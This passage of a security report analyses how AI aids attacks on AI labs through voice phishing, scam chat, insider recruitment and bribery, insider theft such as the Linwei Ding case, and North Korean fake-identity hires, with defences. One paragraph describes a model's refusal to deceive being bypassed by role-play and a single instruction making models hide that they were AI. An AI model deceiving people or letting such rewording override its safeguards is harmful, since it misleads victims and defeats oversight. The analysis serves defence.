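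That group's successor, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, was still looking for human callers in 2026. The alliance of Scattered Spider and two other groups offered women $500 to $1,000 for each call to a help desk and gave them a script, according to *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women* (Miller-Osborn, 2026). TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are hiring women for more authentic social engineering scams* reports that applicants had to answer screening questions and that their pay depended on their "success and hit rate".

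Two months later, criminals could buy an AI alternative. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a crime kit that costs $4,000 plus 10% of the profits. It sends emails with fake security alerts and a phone number. When a victim calls, either an AI agent or a human answers, according to Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job*. The kit is built mainly to steal cryptocurrency exchange and email logins from people who place the call themselves, which is probably easier than persuading a help desk to break its own rules.

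AI is better established in written scams. Between late 2024 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 people from inside scam operations about AI, and all of them said workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages, asked for a reply and copied it back into the chat. Some operations were also testing AI-written opening messages.

| Step | Grade | Best evidence | Main doubt |
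|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the person | Done in the field | Verizon's finding on targeting | How much people direct the AI |
| Research | Done in the field | Mandiant's account; the profiles in Heiding and colleagues' test | Whether public information reveals enough about a secretive lab |
| Pretext | Done in the field | Mandiant's account of personalised lures | Wrong details about the workplace |
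| Contact | Done in the field | AI-written openings in romance scams | Little |
| Live exchange by text | Done in the field, with people involved | Scam workers who paste in AI replies | How well it works on wary experts |
| Live exchange by phone | Shown in tests, and on sale to criminals | ViKing; ATHR | How well it works on a trained help desk |
| Live exchange by video | Done in the field, with a person behind the face | Face swaps in romance scams | Whether AI could also do the talking |
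| Use of what was gained | Done in the field | AI intrusions that used stolen passwords | Staying unnoticed in a closely watched network |

### Why criminals still hire callers

Some criminals keep using people because they cost less than AI. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this was still true of the trafficked workers whom the scam compounds hold by force. But cost can't explain why Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters would pay at least $500 for a call when each of ViKing's successes cost about a dollar.

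The more likely explanation is that a better caller is worth the money. In Verizon's data, 31% of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was $139,875. If every break-in led to a ransom demand, attackers would earn very roughly $43,000 per break-in on average. A $1,000 call would then pay for itself if a human caller raised the chance of success by just over two percentage points.

The group apparently advertised for women because it believed help desks would trust a woman's voice more. An AI system can use a female voice at no extra cost, so the advertisement also suggests that the group thought human callers were better than AI. Habit may also explain the use of human callers, since a gang with a profitable method has no urgent need to replace it.

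Surace's point about workplace experience doesn't explain the hiring, because a recruit with a script has no more experience of the target company than an AI system does. The recruit provides a natural voice and quick reactions, which the AI systems in Li and colleagues' study lacked. Better technology seems more likely to improve AI systems' voices and reactions than their understanding of office politics.

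Model safeguards do not seem to be much of an obstacle. Figueiredo and colleagues' model refused to deceive people until the researchers rewrote the request as a role-play. In the romance-baiting study, one added instruction stopped the models from admitting that they were AI, and the safety filters tested caught none of the conversations. Newer models may refuse more often, but attackers can choose ones that don't.

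Some criminals also keep people for the steps where mistakes matter most. About 87% of the workers in one scam operation handled first contact and trust-building, which are mostly scripted. The operation then passed the victim to a senior specialist, who took the money. Insiders said this stage was too important to leave to AI, because one error could waste weeks of work.

### Whether deception is easier to automate than hacking

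In *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, O'Neill and Heiding (2025) predicted that AI would get good at deceiving people sooner than at breaking into systems. Language models produce plausible approximations, and people tend to overlook small errors and fill in the gaps, so a story that is almost right may work. Computers tolerate fewer errors and will reject a password that is even slightly wrong.

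As predicted, AI mastered written deception before it could hack on its own. It matched experts at phishing emails in 2024, and the first known intrusion without a human at any stage came to light only in November 2026. But AI's hacking ability caught up quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra now takes over AISI's hardest practice network in every attempt, while criminals still hire people to make phone calls.

The best reply to O'Neill and Heiding is that precision also makes hacking easier to learn. An exploit either works or fails, and an AI system can test it thousands of times on a copy of the software without alerting anyone. Developers can use the same clear results to train better models. An AI system can't practise on a copy of a help desk worker, and when a conversation fails, it is often unclear why. So AI may become passable at deception early but still take longer to match the best people, especially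 when the attacker has only one chance.

O'Neill and Heiding described another limit in 2025: AI could not reliably carry out the technical steps that follow a successful deception. That limit has mostly gone, so each successful deception is more useful to an attacker. A caller who gets one password can now hand it to an AI agent and no longer needs a skilled hacker as a partner.

### Defences that don't depend on spotting the lie

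Training helps, but not enough to rely on. The strongest warnings in the ViKing experiment cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 33%. If an attacker could call ten people who had received those warnings, and the calls were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 98% (1 − 0.67^10). Real employees might do better, especially if the first person to get a strange call quickly warned the others.

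Software that detects deception has limits too. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. An email filter also can't stop a call to an employee's own phone.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested sudden requests for video callers to turn their head, change expression or cover part of their face, which can make a face swap glitch. Across 108 live sessions, one signal, the time a caller took to complete the request, scored 0.732, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one genuine caller and one fake, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time. Response time is therefore useful as a warning sign, but too weak to decide who gets access to a lab's secrets.

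Bhatti and colleagues conclude that human perception alone may not be enough. The stronger defences work even if the employee believes the attacker's story.

Hardware login keys are the best example. These small devices hold a separate secret for each website. When an employee logs in, the browser tells the key which site it is connected to, and the key signs a one-time challenge for that site only. On a fake login page, the key either has no matching secret or produces a signature that the real site will reject. Even an employee who believes the lie has nothing useful to type in or read out. Codes sent by text message or shown in an app don't offer this protection, because the employee can give them to a caller, who enters them on the real site.

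Attackers respond by bypassing the security key. Weaknesses in multifactor authentication appeared in 35% of Cisco Talos's cases in early 2026, and attackers often got past the login check by registering a new device to an account they had already compromised. In one case they connected an email program directly to the mail server, which didn't require a second proof of identity. Other attackers steal session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, to avoid logging in at all. A lab therefore has to protect device registration as strictly as login, disable older connection methods and make sessions expire quickly.

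Call-backs protect against impersonation by phone. The help desk worker hangs up and calls the engineer at the number in the company's records. Even a perfect imitation of the engineer's voice then fails, unless the attacker controls the engineer's phone or number, or has changed the number in the records. The company therefore has to protect phone numbers and records too. Calling the real finance chief before paying would probably have stopped the $25 million transfer.

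The strictest rule is to ban account resets by phone. An employee who loses a key has to use a spare or prove who they are in person. Even a help desk worker who believes the caller has no way to reset the account. The rule can lock a travelling employee out of their work for a day or more. That may be too disruptive for most companies, but it seems worthwhile for the few hundred people who can reach a leading lab's most valuable files.

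These measures protect accounts, so they are most useful for model weights and other files that an attacker has to log in to reach. They do much less to protect algorithmic insights, which a researcher can give away in conversation. For those insights, AI's success at building trust over a week of messages is more worrying than its ability to write phishing emails.

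## Recruiting, bribing and threatening insiders

An employee who knowingly helps an attacker can be far more useful than one who falls for a trick. A willing insider can search for the right files, answer questions about them and keep helping for years. Finding and persuading such people used to be work for intelligence officers, but criminals now do it with anonymous messages and adverts.

AI could take over much of the search for willing insiders and many of the conversations with them, though there is no known case of an AI system recruiting one by itself. The work after an insider agrees is harder to automate, because someone has to protect the insider and judge whether they can be trusted. But an attacker who only wants to buy a password can skip most of that work.

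### The recruitment cycle

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, which Burkett published in the CIA's journal in 2013, describes the six steps CIA officers follow to recruit a source. The officer first spots people who might have the information the agency wants, then assesses whether a person really has access and what might motivate them. Next, the officer develops a relationship with the person and tries out small requests. The fourth step is the pitch, an explicit request to spy. The officer then handles the source through training, tasks and meetings. In the last step, the officer passes the source to a colleague or ends contact.

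*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017) describes a case that shows how gradual recruitment can be. In 2006 Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who was secretly collecting information for China, met the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen at a party. Bergersen hoped to leave government for a well-paid consulting job, so Kuo told him he was setting up a defence consultancy in Taiwan and would need partners. Kuo paid for restaurant meals, trips to Las Vegas and Bergersen's gambling. He asked for public reports first, then restricted and classified ones. Bergersen thought the reports were going to Taiwan. Both men later pleaded guilty.

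### Why people agree

The best-known account of spies' motives is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces it to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States.

The categories of motive are hard to apply consistently. Payne and Mienie (2023) add grievance to the list, citing Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain after missing a promotion he thought he deserved. Burkett cites Penkovsky as an example of ideology.

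Burkett's main objection to MICE is that it encourages officers to look for weaknesses and use them for control. He prefers six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, which have the acronym RASCLS:

- Reciprocation: someone who accepts a favour, such as help with a visa, feels they owe one.
- Authority: people tend to comply with an officer who seems to represent a powerful organisation.
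- Scarcity: an offer seems more valuable if it may soon disappear.
- Commitment and consistency: someone who has handed over an internal phone directory will find it easier to hand over something secret.
- Liking: people trust those who resemble them and seem to understand them.
- Social proof: it is reassuring to hear that others have done the same thing safely.

Burkett illustrates the difference with Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 planning to sell some information, just once, for $50,000. The KGB's Victor Cherkashin paid him, then told him that the KGB's only concern was his safety, and that it could protect him only if it knew who might expose him. Ames came for the money, but that doesn't explain why he then wrote down the names of almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union, which was far more than he had planned to sell.

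Burkett's evidence consists of psychology experiments and selected spy stories, so it doesn't prove that officers trained in RASCLS recruit more people. If Burkett is right, AI systems should be good at part of the job, because they can flatter, remember every detail and build up from small requests. Authority and social proof are harder for them, because both depend on the source believing that a real organisation backs the offer. Burkett calls the officer's own presence the ultimate social proof.

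### Who makes the first approach

Herbig's study for the US Defense Department covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015, grouped by when they began.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| Recruited by friends or family | 10% | 16% | 17% |
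| Only or main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Only or main motive: loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Only or main motive: resentment, usually about work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Only or main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Most spies volunteered, and intelligence services recruited only about a quarter of the latest group. Many spies had several motives, so money mattered to more of them than the table shows. It was at least part of the motive for 37 of the 67 people in the latest group (55%). Coercion was nobody's main motive after 1979.

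These figures cover only known cases, which probably makes volunteers look more common than they are. Many volunteers phoned or walked into a foreign embassy, where the FBI was likely to be watching. A source chosen and trained by professionals should be harder to catch. The sample is also mostly people with access to government secrets, while engineers at AI labs may have different loyalties and usually earn much more.

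Still, some insiders help attackers without being patiently recruited. An attacker may do better by making it easy for discontented people to get in touch, which takes much less skill than recruiting them.

### The case for AI recruiters

*The Digital Case Officer* (2025), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, makes a detailed case for using AI to recruit insiders. It describes a system that searches public posts, commercial data and leaked files for people with access and a reason to be unhappy. The system writes a psychological profile of each person, then talks to them through an invented persona. It could keep hundreds of these conversations going for months, far more than any human officer could. It would tailor the pitch to each person's grievances and later advise them on how to avoid getting caught.

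SCSP based its findings on workshops with intelligence and AI experts and on its own research, not on a trial of such a system. The report opens with a fictional story, written by a language model, in which an AI system finds a frustrated foreign researcher. Even in this story, a human officer takes over after about a week of messages and meets the researcher in person, posing as a corporate recruiter.

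The proposal is least convincing on trust. SCSP says an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to make someone betray their country, but also that AI can build trust through long, tailored conversations. The week-long WhatsApp experiment supports the second claim. However, its volunteers risked almost nothing by installing a harmless app, while someone who agrees to steal from their employer risks prison.

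Spotting poses a different problem because willing insiders are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of a lab's 3,000 employees would sell its secrets. An AI system that flagged 90% of them, and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, would list about 150 loyal employees and fewer than three disloyal ones. A human officer could never get to know them all, but an AI system could talk to every one. Scale can therefore make up for poor judgement if the attacker accepts that some of the 150 will report the approach.

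SCSP wants a human to make the final decision to recruit, partly because someone has to be accountable if a source dies. That matters to the CIA but not to a criminal gang. SCSP also warns that a source who discovers they risked their life for a machine may stop cooperating, which could affect any attacker who needs a long relationship. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, retired intelligence officer Jerry O'Shea recalls praying with a religious source from a country that banned religion. It's hard to imagine software filling that role for someone who knew what it was. Someone selling a password for bitcoin has much less reason to care whether the buyer is human.

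### Offers from strangers

Criminals have already made much of recruitment routine. Krebs on Security (2021) described emails that offered employees 40% of a $1 million ransom for releasing malicious software inside their company. The attacker doesn't have to identify or cultivate recruits, because interested employees reply on their own.

*'You'll never need to work again'* describes an offer made to its author, the BBC reporter Joe Tidy. A member of the ransomware group Medusa offered him 15% of any ransom in return for access to his work computer, and soon raised the offer to 25%, which the hacker said would be worth millions. When Tidy asked how he could trust them, they offered a deposit of 0.5 bitcoin, worth about $55,000 at the time.

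The hacker handled the recruitment badly. They wrongly assumed that Tidy had high-level access to the BBC's systems, and may not have realised that he reported on cybercrime. After three days they lost patience and bombarded his phone with login requests, hoping he would approve one. The BBC cut off his access as a precaution, and the hacker eventually disappeared. A chatbot could have sent all the messages and would have kept trying to persuade him for longer.

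Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, which also advertised for phone callers, got further with CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company. The group's members said they had agreed to pay an insider $25,000 for network access (Unit 42, 2025). They also said they received screenshots and session cookies in return, according to Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Fires Insider After Screenshots Sold To Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters*. CrowdStrike had already found and dismissed the insider. It said the insider had shared pictures of their screen but that its systems had not been compromised, according to *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers* (Paganini, 2025). The group responded with more adverts naming the industries where it wanted insiders.

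Tidy writes that police arrested an IT worker in Brazil for selling his login details to hackers. Police said the sale led to a $100 million loss for a bank.

Mass solicitation weakens one of the main reasons to expect recruiters to stay human, which is that a failed pitch can have serious consequences. A criminal using an anonymous account risks little if one person refuses, and can send the same offer to a thousand others. If AI writes the messages, each extra attempt takes almost no effort or money.

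But the method suits some attackers much better than others. An intelligence service that wants a source inside a lab for ten years won't want dozens of employees telling the security team about its offers. Anonymous offers also attract impostors. Tidy was only pretending to consider the deal, and the security researcher who answered the 2021 email had invented a persona. The public knows about these approaches because they failed, so they are poor evidence of how often others succeed.

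### What an insider costs

The theft of customer data from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase shows how cheap insiders can be to bribe. Hackers bribed customer support workers in India, some of whom worked for the outsourcing company TaskUs. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* that these workers earned $500 to $700 a month. The hackers used the data to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to hand over their money. The breach affected more than 69,000 customers, and Coinbase expected it to cost between $180 million and $400 million.

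Lawyers for Coinbase customers allege that the hackers paid $200 for each photo of a customer's account, about a third of a worker's monthly wage. According to Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, they also allege that two workers recruited colleagues and that one sometimes took 200 photos in a day. At $200 each, 200 photos would earn $40,000, which seems too high to be true. TaskUs, the workers' employer, denies the wider conspiracy and says it found only two employees who stole data, although it laid off 226 people.

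The hackers then demanded $20 million to keep the data private. Coinbase refused and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction, according to Fortune (2025).

Researchers at AI labs would presumably want larger bribes than support workers, because they have more to lose. Suppose an insider thinks there is a 10% chance of getting caught and losing ten years of income. A support worker on $600 a month would need at least $7,200 to break even, while a researcher on $1 million a year would need at least $1 million. These are minimums, since they leave out prison, guilt and loyalty to colleagues. But even the researcher's minimum is a tenth of the budget RAND assumes for an OC4 attacker.

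Low bribe prices may help explain why experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought human intelligence threats were highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. They also suggest that a lab should look closely at its lower-paid workers with valuable access, such as IT support staff and contractors. High salaries protect only against bribery, not against insiders who are angry or loyal to another country.

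### Paying, protecting and testing a source

In handling an insider, payment is probably the easiest part to automate, but the attacker still has to convince a stranger that the money will arrive. Medusa tried to do this by proposing a deposit through a criminal forum rather than through a trusted officer. If such arrangements work reliably, an AI recruiter may need little reputation of its own.

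Protection is much harder for an AI to offer. A government can give a recruit a new home and refuse to extradite them, but a chatbot can't do this unless a government is behind it. Eight of the people in Herbig's study fled to the country they had spied for, though none of them had begun spying after 1989. A case involving Twitter and Saudi Arabia shows why a refuge can matter. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter manager, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors said he had received a luxury watch and at least $200,000. They also charged a Twitter engineer with looking up thousands of users' data for the kingdom, but he had left for Saudi Arabia before they could arrest him. He has not stood trial and is presumed innocent.

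A handler also has to work out whether the source is honest. Burkett suggests asking whether the source admits what they don't know, reveals where they get their information and takes reasonable risks to find out more. An AI system could check a source's statements against each other. AI secrets are also easier to verify than political ones, because a thief can run stolen weights or test a new training method on a small model. It's harder to tell whether the source is working with the FBI, and a wrong guess could expose the operation.

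### Threats

An AI system can write a threat and send it to thousands of people. Whether the threat works depends on what the sender knows and what the target thinks the sender will do with that knowledge.

Coercion seems to be rare in espionage, partly because it produces bad sources. Burkett warns that coerced people are often angry and do just enough to avoid punishment, and CIA training discourages the method. That drawback matters less to an attacker who needs only one login, so labs that judge the risk of coercion by its record in espionage may underestimate it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, reports that Anthropic warned in its filing before going public that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure its staff.

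Physical intimidation still requires a person. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against a Russian national over the stalking of a company's employees. Reporters have identified the company as Palantir, which makes software for armies and intelligence agencies. Prosecutors describe a state-sponsored operation to harass employees because the company had helped Ukraine (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’*, 2026). The man has been in custody since a court appearance on 2 November (Maxwell, *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers*, 2026) and has not been convicted.

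*Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) describes a man who, investigators say, was recruited by Russian handlers over Telegram. They allegedly sent him files on employees, with their relatives, home addresses and "strengths and weaknesses", and couriers allegedly brought him three cash payments of $15,000. Police noticed him when he followed a woman for nearly 30 miles. The charges don't mention AI or any attempt to recruit the employees. But an AI system could compile much of the information in those files, which would also help a recruiter or blackmailer. The alleged operation still used people to follow employees, knock on doors and deliver cash.

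| Step | Grade | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Done in the field, for phishing | Attackers who use AI to choose targets | Whether AI can find willing people as well as useful ones |
| Assessing | Shown in tests, in part | Accurate AI-written profiles of strangers | A list of interests doesn't reveal who would break the law |
| Developing | Done in the field, in scams, with people involved | Romance scammers who paste in AI replies | Whether wary employees would respond |
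| Pitching | Not shown | The Medusa offer, which AI could have written | Whether people would commit a crime for an AI persona |
| Paying | Not shown | Software can already send cryptocurrency | Whether insiders would believe the promise |
| Protecting | Not shown | None | It usually takes a government |
| Testing loyalty | Not shown | None | How well AI can recognise a trap |
| Threatening | Not shown | None | Whether the target would believe the threat |

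### How insiders get caught

Insiders often have plenty of time before they are discovered. Just over half of the people in Herbig's latest group, all of whom were eventually discovered, spied for at least a year. In the Coinbase case, the customers' lawyers say the thefts began in September 2024, while Coinbase puts their start in late December. Bitdefender reports that Coinbase's security teams noticed nothing suspicious until January. Police in Hyderabad later arrested a former support agent.

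Employees can shorten that time by reporting offers quickly. Tidy had his editor's approval to play along, but he was still waiting to speak to the BBC's security team when the login requests began. A lab that hears about the first message can warn everyone else and watch for unusual logins. This helps most when the same offer goes to many people, less when an attacker approaches one carefully chosen person, and hardly at all against insiders who volunteer.

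The labs are also hiring people to monitor their own staff. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for these "internal risk" jobs. Such teams can look for employees who open files they don't need. But the CrowdStrike insider and, allegedly, the Coinbase thieves took pictures of their screens, which avoids the alarms that a large download might set off. A support worker who opens 200 customer accounts in a day should still stand out in the company's records, but a researcher who photographs a page of code from their own project probably won't.

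## Employees who steal for themselves and applicants with false identities

Some insiders act without being recruited by an outsider. An employee may decide to take files to a start-up or a new job, and an applicant may get hired under someone else's name.

AI seems to have made little difference to dishonest employees so far. In the best-documented case, an engineer used ordinary office software to steal files that his job allowed him to read. Applicants with false identities have gained much more, because AI can write their applications, alter their faces in video interviews and do much of their work once they are hired. But they usually need an accomplice in the employer's country, and they struggle when an employer insists on meeting its staff in person.

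### How Linwei Ding took Google's files

Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. The job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the systems that train Google's AI models.

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how Ding copied text from Google's documents into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he took more than 1,000 files, an average of about three a day. The files described Google's own AI chips, the machines built around them and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

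The files held more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. As plain text, 2,000 pages take up roughly six megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of a terabyte. An alarm that would catch someone copying model weights could easily miss a theft that small.

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. He spent the following winter in China and joined the start-up's meetings with investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. One of its documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

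Google logged file transfers, compared the location of each login with the employee's badge scans, and limited sensitive documents to the staff who needed them. But Ding was one of those staff, and Google didn't discover his uploads until 19 months after they began.

Ding's carelessness alerted Google. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account. When an investigator questioned him, Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no intention of leaving. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

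Google locked Ding's laptop and searched his network history only after learning on 29 December that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The search revealed the earlier uploads. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

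The main failure was that nobody checked Google's record of the uploads for more than a year, even after Google caught Ding making another upload. A search of his history on 8 December would probably have uncovered the whole theft three weeks earlier. Google seems to have relied instead on a signed promise from Ding, whom it was investigating.

### What the courts decided

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a charge that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The jury took three hours to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage ones, Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports.

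Chhabria found no sign that Ding meant to give the secrets to Chinese officials. The evidence suggested only that he later "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The case therefore looks much more like theft for personal gain than the work of a foreign agent.

It's also unclear how much harm the theft did. Trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. But The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone or opened the notes after uploading them.

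Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding received one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and a $2,500 fine. He was also ordered to repay nearly $190,000, about a year of the salary the start-up had offered him. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department later sanctioned his business network and that he is appealing his conviction. A sentence this short may not deter an engineer who expects to found a valuable company.

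### Other cases at AI labs and chip makers

In August 2025 the AI lab xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in a US federal court. xAI alleged that Li copied confidential files to a personal device in July, after selling about $7 million of company shares and around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. It also accused him of renaming files and deleting logs to hide the copying. xAI said it found the copying in its security logs after Li resigned, and that he then admitted in writing to taking files. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI, without deciding whether xAI's claims were true.

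If xAI is right, its monitoring caught the copying too late. Both companies had records of the copying but read them only after the engineer had decided to leave. A lab could check recent file transfers as soon as someone resigns and reduce access for staff who are about to leave. Neither measure would have stopped Ding's early uploads, because he stayed at Google for another year and a half.

In February 2026 US prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing processor secrets from Google and other technology companies, some of which allegedly ended up in Iran. According to the prosecutors, after Google cut off one engineer's access, she signed a statement that she had shared nothing. They also allege that she later photographed secrets on the work screen of her husband, who worked at another company. If these allegations are true, Google again could not rely on a signed promise, and file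 monitoring would probably have missed the photographs.

A man working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor design data and received a sentence of time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that a Chinese spy plot had targeted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. US intelligence officials reportedly believed that a Chinese executive had been passing information to Beijing. *AI and spies* (2026) describes her as linked to Megaspeed, a data centre company suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair, and China called the spying allegations baseless. Nvidia opened an investigation but said its board had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised its secrets.

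Huang lost his job on 12 November, and Nvidia soon reinstated him. AP's *NVIDIA CEO faces Senate hearing over spy scandal* (2026) reports that on 3 December he told senators that smugglers had probably taken Nvidia chips into China, but that he had no evidence the woman was a spy. One senator asked about a phone and laptop the woman had had access to. Huang had returned both to Nvidia and said he would "love to cooperate" with a forensic examination.

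A spy allegedly targeted Huang, which would make this a case of slowly cultivating a source rather than of an employee stealing, but the allegation is unproven. If someone outside Nvidia did read his devices, the weak control was the protection of his phone and laptop in his private life. A hardware login key does little to protect a device after its owner has logged in and left the room.

### How North Korean remote workers get hired

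US officials say thousands of North Koreans work abroad in IT and send most of their pay to their government. Sanctions make it illegal for American companies to employ them, so they apply for remote jobs under false identities.

In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that placed workers in American companies under false identities. The US Justice Department said the scheme placed workers at 309 companies, including an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company.

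The workers first need an identity, and they usually use a real person's because an invented person would have no employment or credit history. A background check then finds a real person with a clean record, so the employer has no obvious reason to look further. Chapman's scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans.

Applicants then interview, usually by video. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews and a background check. The worker had used a stolen American identity and a stock photo altered with AI. KnowBe4 discovered the deception only after it sent the new hire a work computer and the new hire immediately loaded malicious software onto it.

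The employer sends a laptop to an address in the United States, where a helper connects it to the internet. The worker controls it from abroad, but the employer sees an ordinary American connection. Investigators found more than 90 laptops in Chapman's home. Such places are called laptop farms, and in June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected ones across 16 states.

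The worker then does the job and collects the wages, often through accounts that helpers opened in the United States. Chapman's scheme brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. That is well below a year's pay for most American software engineers, so many of the jobs probably lasted less than a year.

Some workers also steal. In December 2024 the Justice Department charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that it said earned at least $88 million in about six years. Prosecutors alleged that some workers took source code and threatened to publish it unless the employer paid. In June 2025 they accused four other North Koreans of using remote jobs to steal more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency. In a separate case announced the same day, they said that someone overseas had gained access to restricted military data at a California company that develops AI-powered equipment.

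Extortion may be especially attractive to a worker whose employer has become suspicious, because the job is about to end anyway. If the employer cuts off access a day late, the worker may already have copied the files.

### What AI has taken over

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to write CVs, prepare for interviews, pass coding tests and do their daily work. Some seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without AI. North Korea used to train its workers for years before sending them out. If AI can replace much of that training, the scheme will be less limited by the number of available workers.

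Altering a face is now easy too. In a 2025 test by Unit 42, a researcher with no image manipulation experience used a five-year-old computer to create a fake identity that could work in a live interview. It took 70 minutes. The same year, a co-founder of the security company Vidoc became suspicious of a job applicant and asked him to hold a hand in front of his face, which can disrupt a face swap. The applicant refused, and the interview ended.

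A face swap is most useful when one person interviews for several jobs or has to match a stolen identity document. A person usually still does the talking, perhaps with an AI system suggesting answers on another screen. An employer can test for this by asking about small details of past work and following up quickly, though a nervous honest applicant may also answer slowly.

AI can't plug in a laptop or collect a parcel, but it might recruit someone to do so, since Chapman's involvement began with a LinkedIn message from a stranger. However, police can arrest any helper, who may then identify the others.

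| Step | Grade | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an identity | Done in the field, with people involved | The altered photo at KnowBe4 | A convincing history still comes from a real person |
| Applying | Done in the field | Anthropic's 2025 account | Little |
| Passing a video interview | Done in the field, with a person behind the face | The Vidoc applicant | Whether AI could also do the talking |
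| Receiving the laptop | Not shown | None | It takes someone at the address |
| Doing the daily work | Done in the field, with people involved | Anthropic's 2025 account | Whether AI could keep a false applicant in a senior research job |
| Collecting wages | Not shown | None | Banks check who opens an account |
| Stealing files | Done in the field, by other attackers | AI intrusions that copied customer data | Whether an employer would notice an unusual user |

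An office job removes most of these advantages. Face swaps and laptop farms are of little use against an employer who hands over the laptop in person, checks the applicant's face against an identity document and expects to see them every week. The attacker has to send a real person who can do the work, either under their own name or under a very well-made false identity. That costs far more and is mainly an option for intelligence services.

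### False applicants at AI labs

Anthropic said in its 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had faced, and expected to keep facing, "individuals seeking employment under false identities", Constantin reports. Anthropic was describing something that had already happened, unlike the many remote possibilities that companies list in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

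The statement doesn't say that anybody was hired or that the applicants came from North Korea. Other large companies see the same problem. Amazon's chief security officer said in December 2025 that the company had blocked more than 1,800 suspected North Korean applicants since April 2024.

Most North Korean workers want a salary, which is easier to get from a company with less demanding interviews. An AI lab's research jobs may be among the hardest to get this way, because interviewers ask about published work and often know the applicant's former colleagues. Remote contractors and support staff get less scrutiny. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict vetting, but when an applicant uses a stolen identity, vetting mostly checks the real owner's record.

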